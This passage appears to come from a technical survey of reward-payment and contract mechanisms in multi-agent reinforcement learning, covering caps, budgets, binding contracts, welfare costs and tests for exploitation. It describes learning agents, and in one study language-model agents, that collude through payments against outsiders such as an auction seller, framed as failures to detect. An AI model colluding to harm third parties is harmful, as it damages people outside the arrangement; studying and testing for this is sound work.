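A cap has to exceed what the recipient gives up, or no payment can change its behaviour. Yang and colleagues chose their caps for this reason. The giver's gain suggests an upper limit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers the recipient's reward by 1 and raises the giver's by 2, so a cap just under 2 would allow useful payments and exclude those that leave the giver worse off. The cap of 3 lets a giver give away more reward than it gains from the recipient's cooperation.

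Cleanup has no such obvious limit, because the value of removing one piece of waste depends on how much is left and who picks the apples. A cap on each payment also does little to limit total spending. The harvester overspent without ever exceeding its cap of 2. The cap applies separately to each recipient, so a giver with nine neighbours could spend nine times as much as a giver with one.

### Balanced payments and budgets

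A balanced rule stops agents from profiting by exchanging gifts, but it doesn't protect the giver. The harvester could have made the same payments under a balanced rule, and its loss would then have reduced its policy's reward too. Balance also gives an ordinary learner a reason to stop giving.

A budget that grows with the giver's earnings would limit overspending more directly. If the harvester could have given away half a point for each of its 40 apples, it would have paid 20 and kept 20. Both agents would then have done better than independent learners, provided the cleaner still cleaned for that amount. But Cleanup starts with no apples, so a giver whose budget also started at zero could pay nothing for the first cleaning, which makes the apples grow. The giver therefore needs a starting allowance or credit.

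Neither rule stops collusion against a third party. If a group $G$ makes balanced payments only among its members, then

$$\sum_{i\in G}v_i=\sum_{i\in G}u_i$$

where $u_i$ is what agent $i$ gets from the game and $v_i$ is what it has after payments. The group cannot raise its total through the payments themselves, but it can still raise it by taking from someone outside. The colluding bidders did this with balanced payments, and the seller bore the loss. A budget is a weak obstacle because a collusive payment can be tiny. In the second-price auction, 0.01 was enough to keep a rival from bidding for an item worth 1. A budget low enough to prevent that would prevent almost any useful payment.

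### Contracts that everyone must accept

Another way to protect an agent is to let it refuse the arrangement before anyone acts. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds such a stage to Markov games. One agent proposes a contract that specifies how much reward will pass between the agents for each combination of state and actions, with all transfers summing to zero. If every agent accepts, the program applies the contract for the rest of the game, and if any agent refuses, the original rewards stay in force. Agents can still take any action, but they cannot avoid the transfers, so a giver cannot withhold reward once the recipient has learned to cooperate.

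In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, suppose the contract makes any agent that defects pay the other 1.5. A lone defector then gets 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, and its partner gets −3 + 1.5 = −1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel and each gets −2. Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whether the other agent cooperates or defects. Both agents should accept the contract, because they expect −1 with it and −2 without it. Refusing a contract is more useful than discarding a LIO payment, because an agent can refuse before it acts but can discard a payment only after it has done the work.

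Christoffersen and colleagues prove that with a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium yields the highest total reward possible in the original game. Let $W^*$ be that total and $V_j$ what agent $j$ would get without a contract. No agent accepts less than its $V_j$, so the proposer can get at most

$$W^*-\sum_{j\neq i}V_j$$

The proposer can reach this limit with a contract that imposes a prohibitive transfer on any agent that departs from the best joint plan and includes a payment on signing that leaves each of the other agents with exactly $V_j$. Only a plan that yields $W^*$ reaches the limit, so a self-interested proposer chooses one. The other agents are then indifferent between accepting and refusing, but they cannot refuse in equilibrium because the proposer could always win them over by offering slightly more.

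The proof also shows that the proposer can keep the entire gain from a contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, $W^*$ is −2 and the other agent gets −2 without a contract, so the proposer can get 0. It offers to make cooperation binding in return for a payment of 1 on signing. Both agents then cooperate, and the other agent ends with −2, the same as under mutual defection. This isn't exploitation as defined here. Christoffersen and colleagues advise designers who want a fairer split to limit the transfers, but warn that this may lower the total reward.

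The theorem assumes that agents observe the full state, and that either the contract can depend on everyone's actions or the next state reveals who deviated. It also allows transfers as large as $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that is 100 times $R_{\max}$. Agents that follow the contract never pay this amount, but the threat works only if they could pay it, which a strict cap or budget would prevent. Simple games need much smaller transfers, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma any transfer above 1 is enough.

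The guarantee fails when more than one agent can propose. In Christoffersen and colleagues' example, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 1 may propose only as long as it cooperates and agent 2 defects. Once that pattern ends, the right to propose passes to agent 2. The agents can then settle on agent 1 cooperating while agent 2 defects, for a total reward of −3 per round instead of −2. An agent may choose a contract for its effect on later bargaining, even if this lowers the total reward.

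### Learning to propose and accept

Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of two, four and eight agents, with five runs for each setting. They reduced every contract to one number for the agents to choose. In Cleanup it was a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed, and in Harvest it was a charge of up to 10 for eating an apple with fewer than four others nearby. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance was behind slower cars. The ambulance lost 100 for every step of delay, while each car lost only 1, so the ambulance could profitably pay the cars to let it through.

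With standard reinforcement learning, agents with contracts reached full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma in all three group sizes. The same training did less well in Cleanup with four or eight agents, because the proposer had to judge contracts before the others had learned how to act under them, and could settle early on a poor one. A two-stage method, MOCA, reduces this problem. For the first nine tenths of training, it imposes randomly chosen contracts so that the agents learn to act under many of them. It then freezes that behaviour and trains the agents only to propose and accept contracts.

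Agents trained with MOCA did better than separately trained agents and agents with gifting in nearly every game. In the grid and traffic games, they usually matched or exceeded a single controller trained on the total reward. The controller is a weaker baseline than it sounds, because it must choose among all combinations of the agents' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. In Harvest with two agents, separate training did best, since two agents on a large map hardly compete.

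These results show that agents can learn to use a well-chosen contract, but not that they can discover what a contract should reward, because the designer had already identified cleaning and sparse apples as the things to pay or charge for. The results are also weak evidence about the right to refuse. During training, MOCA considers only two randomly chosen agents when deciding whether the group accepts a proposal, in order to help exploration. With eight agents, the other five non-proposers have no say in that decision.

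### When binding offers are not enough

*Endogenous games and mechanisms* found that the outcome can still be inefficient when each player makes its own binding offer. The games it analyses include contributions to public goods, the use of commons and competition between firms.

A different Prisoner's Dilemma shows how this can happen. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Suppose some pair of offers has led both to cooperate. Player 1 could change its offer to return whatever player 2 has promised and to pay player 2 slightly more than 1 for cooperating while player 1 defects. Player 2 would then cooperate, and player 1 would keep almost 4. Player 2 has the same option. Both would keep their current offers only if each already received about 4, or 8 in total, but the game yields at most 6. Mutual cooperation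 therefore cannot last under any fixed pair of offers.

A contract that both players must accept avoids this, because neither can revise it alone. If player 1 is the only proposer, it can propose that a defector pay the other player more than 2, and that player 2 pay it 2 on signing. Both then cooperate, and player 1 gets 5 while player 2 gets 1. But separate promises don't always fail. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, an agent that defects and pays for the other's cooperation gets just under −1, which is no better than mutual cooperation. If each agent promises exactly 1 for cooperation, neither can gain by changing its promise.

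*Alternate contracts for side payments* analyses two players who make binding offers, and finds more efficiency "of a certain type" when they take turns than when they make offers simultaneously. Agents that all train incentive functions at once are more like players making simultaneous offers than like a single proposer, and their offers aren't binding.

### Contracts between two agents

Requiring everyone's consent protects only agents that have a vote. In 2020, Hughes and colleagues tested contracts that needed only two agents to agree. At each step, every agent could name a partner and an action for each of them to take. If two agents made matching offers, the program blocked all their other actions, so neither could back out.

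The experiments used the three-player game in which agents give away or discard pieces and those with the most pieces share a prize of 1. Without contracts, everyone discarded and got 1/3. When two agents could sign contracts with each other, they exchanged pieces and got 1/2 each, while the third got nothing. When all three could sign, they competed for partners, and agents that signed more contracts tended to finish with more pieces. Binding promises let partners trust each other, but also let them shut out the third player. If the contract had required all three signatures, the third player could have refused to sign and kept its 1/3.

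These contracts fix actions but transfer no reward. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that no agent would sign one to clean in Cleanup, because the agent would do the work and get nothing in return. A reward transfer can compensate the cleaner without the designer having to specify each movement.

Hughes and colleagues also tried contracts that agents could break. An agent had six steps to keep its promise and lost 1 unit of reward if it failed. Early in training, agents acted at random and often broke their contracts, so they would have learned never to sign. Similarly, LIO payments disappear when the cost weight is too large, because the agent learns about the cost before it can learn about the benefit. To keep agents from abandoning contracts, Hughes and colleagues made them propose a randomly selected contract with a probability of at least one half whenever two of them were free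 to sign. The agents first signed agreements not to give, then discovered the value of exchanging pieces. They still gave less than under unbreakable contracts, probably because partners sometimes failed to deliver. The penalty did not go to the injured partner, so each breach reduced total reward.

### Welfare after costs

Even a payment that succeeds in producing cooperation can cost more than the cooperation is worth. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, analyse an outside institution that pays cooperators. Their players don't learn by reinforcement. They tend to copy others with higher payoffs. In the simplest game, a cooperator gives up $c$ to provide a benefit of $b$. The institution spends $q$ on each cooperator, which raises that player's payoff by $aq$. If $i$ players cooperate, the total payoff minus the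 institution's spending is

$$i\,\big[(b-c)-(1-a)q\big]$$

When $a$ is below 1, some of the money is lost to, for example, fees. In one of their examples, the population is 100, $b = 2$ and $c = 1$. The institution has to raise a cooperator's payoff by about 1.02 to make cooperating as good as defecting. If $a = 0.8$, this costs 1.28 per cooperator, and each cooperator adds 0.74 to welfare. If $a = 0.5$, it costs 2.04, and each cooperator reduces welfare by 0.02. The institution could then achieve widespread cooperation but leave the population slightly worse off than if everyone had defected.

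The best payment therefore depends on the designer's aim. A designer who wants a certain level of cooperation at the lowest cost pays just enough to reach it. One who wants as much cooperation as possible keeps paying more, because each increase makes cooperation a little more common. That extra spending can lower welfare when $a$ is below 1. When $a$ is above 1, the payments are unbacked and welfare can rise simply because the institution spends more, so a designer who judges results by welfare may mistake created reward for a better outcome.

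Nguyen and colleagues prove that when players respond strongly to differences in payoff, the best payment is either zero or close to the amount that makes cooperating and defecting equally good. This result depends partly on how they measure welfare. They sum it over all steps before the population becomes uniform, so a payment that prolongs the mixed phase scores higher. The effect is clearest at $a = 1$, where the payment is a pure transfer and each cooperator always adds $b-c$, yet measured welfare still falls when the payment becomes large because the population becomes uniform sooner. A builder can therefore rely more safely on the cost per cooperator than on the exact optimum.

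Punishment is more expensive by this measure, because the punished player's loss adds to what the institution spends. With 100 players and equal efficiency, reward gives higher welfare at every level of spending if $a$ is at least about 0.09. A fine paid to the injured agent, like the 1.5 in the formal contract, avoids that waste.

In a second model, players can also reward or punish one another at their own expense. In *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had 10,000 players on a grid play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. Punishment by other players produced the most cooperation, while rewards were better for welfare. An institution that paid ordinary cooperators got no more cooperation than one that did nothing. Paying the players who rewarded or punished others worked better, especially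 paying the punishers.

Rewards do better partly because of the model's assumptions. When a player spends 0.6 to change another's payoff by 3, a reward adds 2.4 to the total payoff and a punishment removes 3.6. A payment that gave the recipient exactly what the giver spent would add nothing. The institution's support also mattered only when players could affect one another strongly. At the same cost of 0.6, cooperation fell to nearly zero under every policy when the effect was 0.4 or 1. These players copied strategies and did not learn what to pay, so it remains open whether a designer of learning agents should subsidise givers rather than helpful recipients.

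### What each rule prevents

The rules can be combined, and a builder will usually need more than one:

| Rule | Failure it prevents or limits | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cost weight near 0 | Payments vanish before recipients respond | Pointless payments and overspending |
| Full charge to the incentive function | Payments with no benefit | The giver stops paying too early |
| Cap on each payment | Very large single payments | Overspending across many steps |
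| Balanced payments | Agents create reward by exchanging gifts | Givers stop paying; collusion against outsiders |
| Budget tied to earnings | The giver spends more than it earns | Cheap collusion; no money to start cooperation |
| Contract that all agents must accept | The giver stops paying; harm to an agent that can refuse | The proposer keeps the gain; harm to outsiders without a vote |
| Binding contract between two agents | Either partner backs out | The pair colludes against a third agent |
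| Welfare measured after costs | Cooperation that costs more than it is worth | An unfair split; created reward that looks like a gain |

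## Testing whether the payments do what they should

A payment channel can raise the group's total reward while leaving one agent worse off, or while harming someone whose reward nobody recorded. A builder needs several tests to find such failures, because each test can miss something:

| Test | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Record each agent's extrinsic return, payments made and payments received | Unpaid work, overspending, created reward | Whether an agent would do better without the channel |
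| Train again without the channel | Exploitation | Exploitation, if the agents also learn badly without payments |
| Stop the payments and keep training | Cooperation that lasts only while someone pays | Recipients that keep working at a loss |
| Replace the partner | Payments for the wrong behaviour | Tricks that none of the chosen partners try |
| Measure effects on outsiders | Collusion | Harm to anyone left out of the records |

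### An Escape Room audit

In two-agent Escape Room, one agent (the worker) pulls the lever and the other (the winner) leaves by the door. Suppose the winner pays the worker 1.5 from its own reward:

| | Worker | Winner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic return | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| Payment received | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Payment made | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Return after payments | 0.5 | 8.5 | 9 |
| Return if the winner stops paying | −1 | 10 | 9 |

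The collective return is 9 whether or not the winner pays, and each agent's extrinsic return is also the same in both cases, so exploitation is visible only when the payments are counted. The worker gains 0.5 if the winner pays and loses 1 if it doesn't, when it could have had 0 by staying at the start.

The tester has to record payments even if training doesn't subtract them from the reward the giver's policy learns from. Under LIO's rule, the two policies would learn from rewards of 0.5 and 10, which total 10.5, and the winner would appear to have paid nothing.

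The record should also cover many episodes, because Yang and colleagues observed that a LIO agent may skip payments in some episodes once the recipient is likely to cooperate anyway. A worker that takes a penalty of 1 in every episode and receives 1.5 in two out of three averages a net reward of 0, so if it were paid any less often, it would be worse off than staying put.

### Comparing each agent with a run without the channel

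The exploitation measure from Chelărescu's thesis compares each agent's return with its return when no agent can pay. This measure can miss unpaid work if the agents also do badly without payments, as ordinary learners do in the original Escape Room. A builder should therefore also compare each agent's return with what it could secure by itself, which is 0 in the Escape Room.

An experiment with language models shows why the comparison has to be made for each agent. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played four social dilemmas in every combination, with and without contracts for balanced payments. The models proposed contracts, voted on them and decided whether to accept the winning contract. The average score rose from 0.07 without contracts to 0.80 with them, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

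Every model did better on average with contracts, but the gains were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash, run without reasoning, scored 1.14 with contracts, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated. GPT-4o had the lowest score, 0.45, but that was 0.58 higher than without contracts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the least, about 0.45, although its score varied widely. These averages cover many games and partners, so some pairings could have done worse with contracts. The models chose their actions by following instructions, without any training on the payments, so the results are weak evidence of what reinforcement learners would do.

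### Stopping the payments

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, tested whether cooperation lasts once payments end. Their payer is an outside planner that can reward or fine two learning agents and, like a LIO agent, takes into account how they will learn from this. They trained the agents for 4,000 episodes with the planner, switched it off and trained them for another 4,000. The table shows the probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs:

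| Game | No planner | With planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Full cooperation lasted only in Stag Hunt, the only one of the three games where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium without payments. The Chicken runs varied widely, and cooperation might have fallen further with more training, so a tester should keep training the agents until their behaviour settles.

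In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the size of the payments at the end of training would have been a misleading measure of whether the agents still needed the planner. The planner first rewarded cooperation, then switched to fining defection once the agents rarely defected. Payments fell towards zero because there was little defection left to fine, but the agents still needed the threat of a fine to keep cooperating.

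Cooperation that continues during this test can be a bad sign. A worker in Escape Room that has almost stopped exploring may keep pulling the lever for a reward of −1. The tester can detect this by checking the worker's return and repeating the test with more exploration.

Baumann and colleagues also tried a planner that could only move reward between the two agents. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation then averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 45.3 percentage points. Seven runs near 99% and three near zero would produce these figures. The average may therefore not resemble any single run, so a builder should look at each run separately.

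### The Harvest re-test

Lupu and Precup tested trained agents without gifting and without further training. They had saved the agents' networks at regular intervals during the Harvest experiment. For the test, they switched off both the gifting beam and the tagging beam, and each agent took the remaining action its network rated highest.

No group returned to sustainable harvesting after becoming greedy. Their recovery in the original experiment had depended largely on tagging, and they had not learned enough restraint to manage without it. The zero-sum group declined more slowly. Between about episodes 1,500 and 3,000, its agents harvested more sustainably than the others and sometimes left isolated apples alone. Lupu and Precup attribute this to gifts that encouraged restraint during training.

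The re-test leaves some doubt about the cause because it removed gifting and tagging together and gave the agents no chance to adapt. Late in training, tagging had kept many agents out of play, but the re-test put all ten on the map at once. A builder could separate these effects by switching off gifting alone, tagging alone, and both, each with and without further training.

### Replacing the partner

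A giver may pay its usual partner correctly but still have learned the wrong rule. Yang and colleagues tested what a LIO agent was paying for in Cleanup by pairing the apple-picking agent with three scripted partners at several points in training. One cleaned waste, one fired the cleaning beam but missed, and one moved around the river without cleaning. They measured the payments to each partner over 20 episodes on the smaller map.

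At episodes 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000, the giver paid much more for successful cleaning than for misses. After episode 40,000, when its real partner cleaned reliably, it also paid for misses.

The design of the incentive function may have made this easier. It receives an image of the map and a signal that shows which agents fired their cleaning beams. The signal is the same for a hit and a miss, so the function has to use the image to tell them apart. Once the real partner stopped missing, the signal alone was enough to predict useful work, so training did little to keep the function using the image.

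A recipient could exploit this by firing the beam where there is no waste. The scripted partners did not learn, so the probe could not show whether an agent would learn to do this. A builder could test it by freezing the incentive function and training a new recipient to collect as much payment as possible. The probe also could not show why the real cleaner stopped work for a while around episode 30,000, when the giver still distinguished hits from misses. None of the scripted partners picked apples or left the river, so the probe would not have detected payments for those actions.

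Tests with learned partners can vary the makeup of the whole group. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, describe two arrangements. In resident mode, most of the group uses the policy under test and a minority uses another. In visitor mode, an agent with the policy under test joins a group that mostly uses other policies. For a payment channel, resident mode could show whether givers keep paying a newcomer that does no work, and visitor mode could show whether a single giver loses reward among unfamiliar agents.

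The mix of partners can change how agents rank. In a public goods game with contracts, Tewolde and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B did second best when all six models were equally common. When they simulated users switching to better-performing models, it fell to second worst.

A Schelling diagram shows such effects for every possible mix of two policies. It plots the average reward an agent would get by cooperating or by defecting, for each number of cooperators among the others. Willis and colleagues made these diagrams by combining policies trained with and without reward sharing. If the rewards include payments, the diagram also shows the group size at which an agent would gain by defecting.

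The result depends on the policies. In the version of Harvest that Willis and colleagues used, an agent always did better by defecting. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a different version and trained its cooperators on the group's total reward. There, an agent did better by cooperating if all the others did. A diagram therefore can't rule out a more profitable way to defect.

### Measuring effects on outsiders

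Colluding agents can pass every test described so far. In the first-price auction described earlier, both bidders gained at the seller's expense. The seller was not one of the learning agents, so a record of the agents' rewards would not include the seller's loss.

The tester should list everyone the agents can affect and measure their results with and without the payment channel. If an outsider has no reward in the program, the tester needs another measure, such as a seller's revenue or the number of apples left for other users. At least one test should have three or more agents and let only some of them pay one another, to reveal whether those agents ally against the rest.

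This comparison measures only the harm that payments add, because any loss from tacit collusion appears in both runs. To find the seller's total loss, the tester has to compare revenue with what truthful bidding would produce.

### What the usual social measures hide

Many studies summarise a group's behaviour with measures from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), which introduced efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Lupu and Precup replace efficiency with average return per agent, which differs from efficiency only by a constant factor when there are no gifts. They count gifts in the return, so under a budget rule the average can rise even if the agents pick no more apples.

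Equality is 1 minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. For $N$ agents with returns $R_i$,

$$E=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|R_i-R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}$$

In the Escape Room audit, equality is 0.56 when the winner pays and 0.39 when it doesn't. Equality therefore shows a difference that the total doesn't, but not which agent gained. A payment of 9.5 would leave the worker with 8.5 and the winner with 0.5, and equality would again be 0.56.

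The formula also fails when returns are negative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection gives each agent −2 and an equality score of 1. If a defecting giver pays 1.2 for cooperation, the returns are −1.2 and −1.8, and the score is 1.1. If the giver then stops paying while the other agent still cooperates, the returns are 0 and −3, and the score rises to 1.5. The most unequal of these outcomes therefore gets the highest score. Negative returns distorted the equality scores early in Lupu and Precup's zero-sum runs, when agents gave away more reward than they collected.

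Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect extrinsic reward. In a 1,000-step episode, an agent that picks apples at a steady rate scores about 500, and one that strips the map early scores much less. But an agent that picks only one apple, at step 900, scores 900. Sustainability therefore has to be interpreted alongside the size of the harvest, excluding gifts.

Peace is the average number of agents that have not been tagged out of the game. A low score can make a group look more aggressive than it is. During the collapse in Harvest, the zero-sum group had the lowest peace score, although it fired less often than the others.

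Counts of particular actions or resources can fill some of these gaps, but they have flaws too. Guo and colleagues measure restraint in Harvest by the number of apples left on the map. That number also stays high if agents pick nothing, so a group can score well even when it has stopped doing its task.

### Evaluation suites that could run these tests

SocialJax is the most practical starting point for reinforcement learners. It has nine environments, including Cleanup and three versions of Harvest, and a behaviour measure for each. It also has built-in reward sharing at fixed fractions. In one environment, agents can give each other tokens that become more valuable when given away. Anyone building a test on it would still have to add a learned incentive function and a record of payments.

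Its speed matters because these tests require many training runs. Guo and colleagues report that a billion steps of the Coin Game take under 3 hours on one graphics processor. Melting Pot, an older suite, takes about 150 hours on the same machine with a common training library. Fifty such runs would therefore take under 150 hours instead of about 7,500.

CoopEval already tests language-model agents with and without balanced payments, and in every combination of partners. It measures only the players' payoffs, so testing for collusion would require adding an outsider. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can harm others, and they leave gifting to future work.

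The Concordia contest, which Smith and colleagues describe, tests agents with partners and situations that their developers have not seen. Its five text-based settings include haggling over prices and organising a strike. Entrants averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest, and several reported much better results in the practice scenarios than in the final ones. All the agents ran on the same small model from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The drop is still a reason to keep some partners and environments out of training, because a payment rule that works in the games used to tune it may fail elsewhere.
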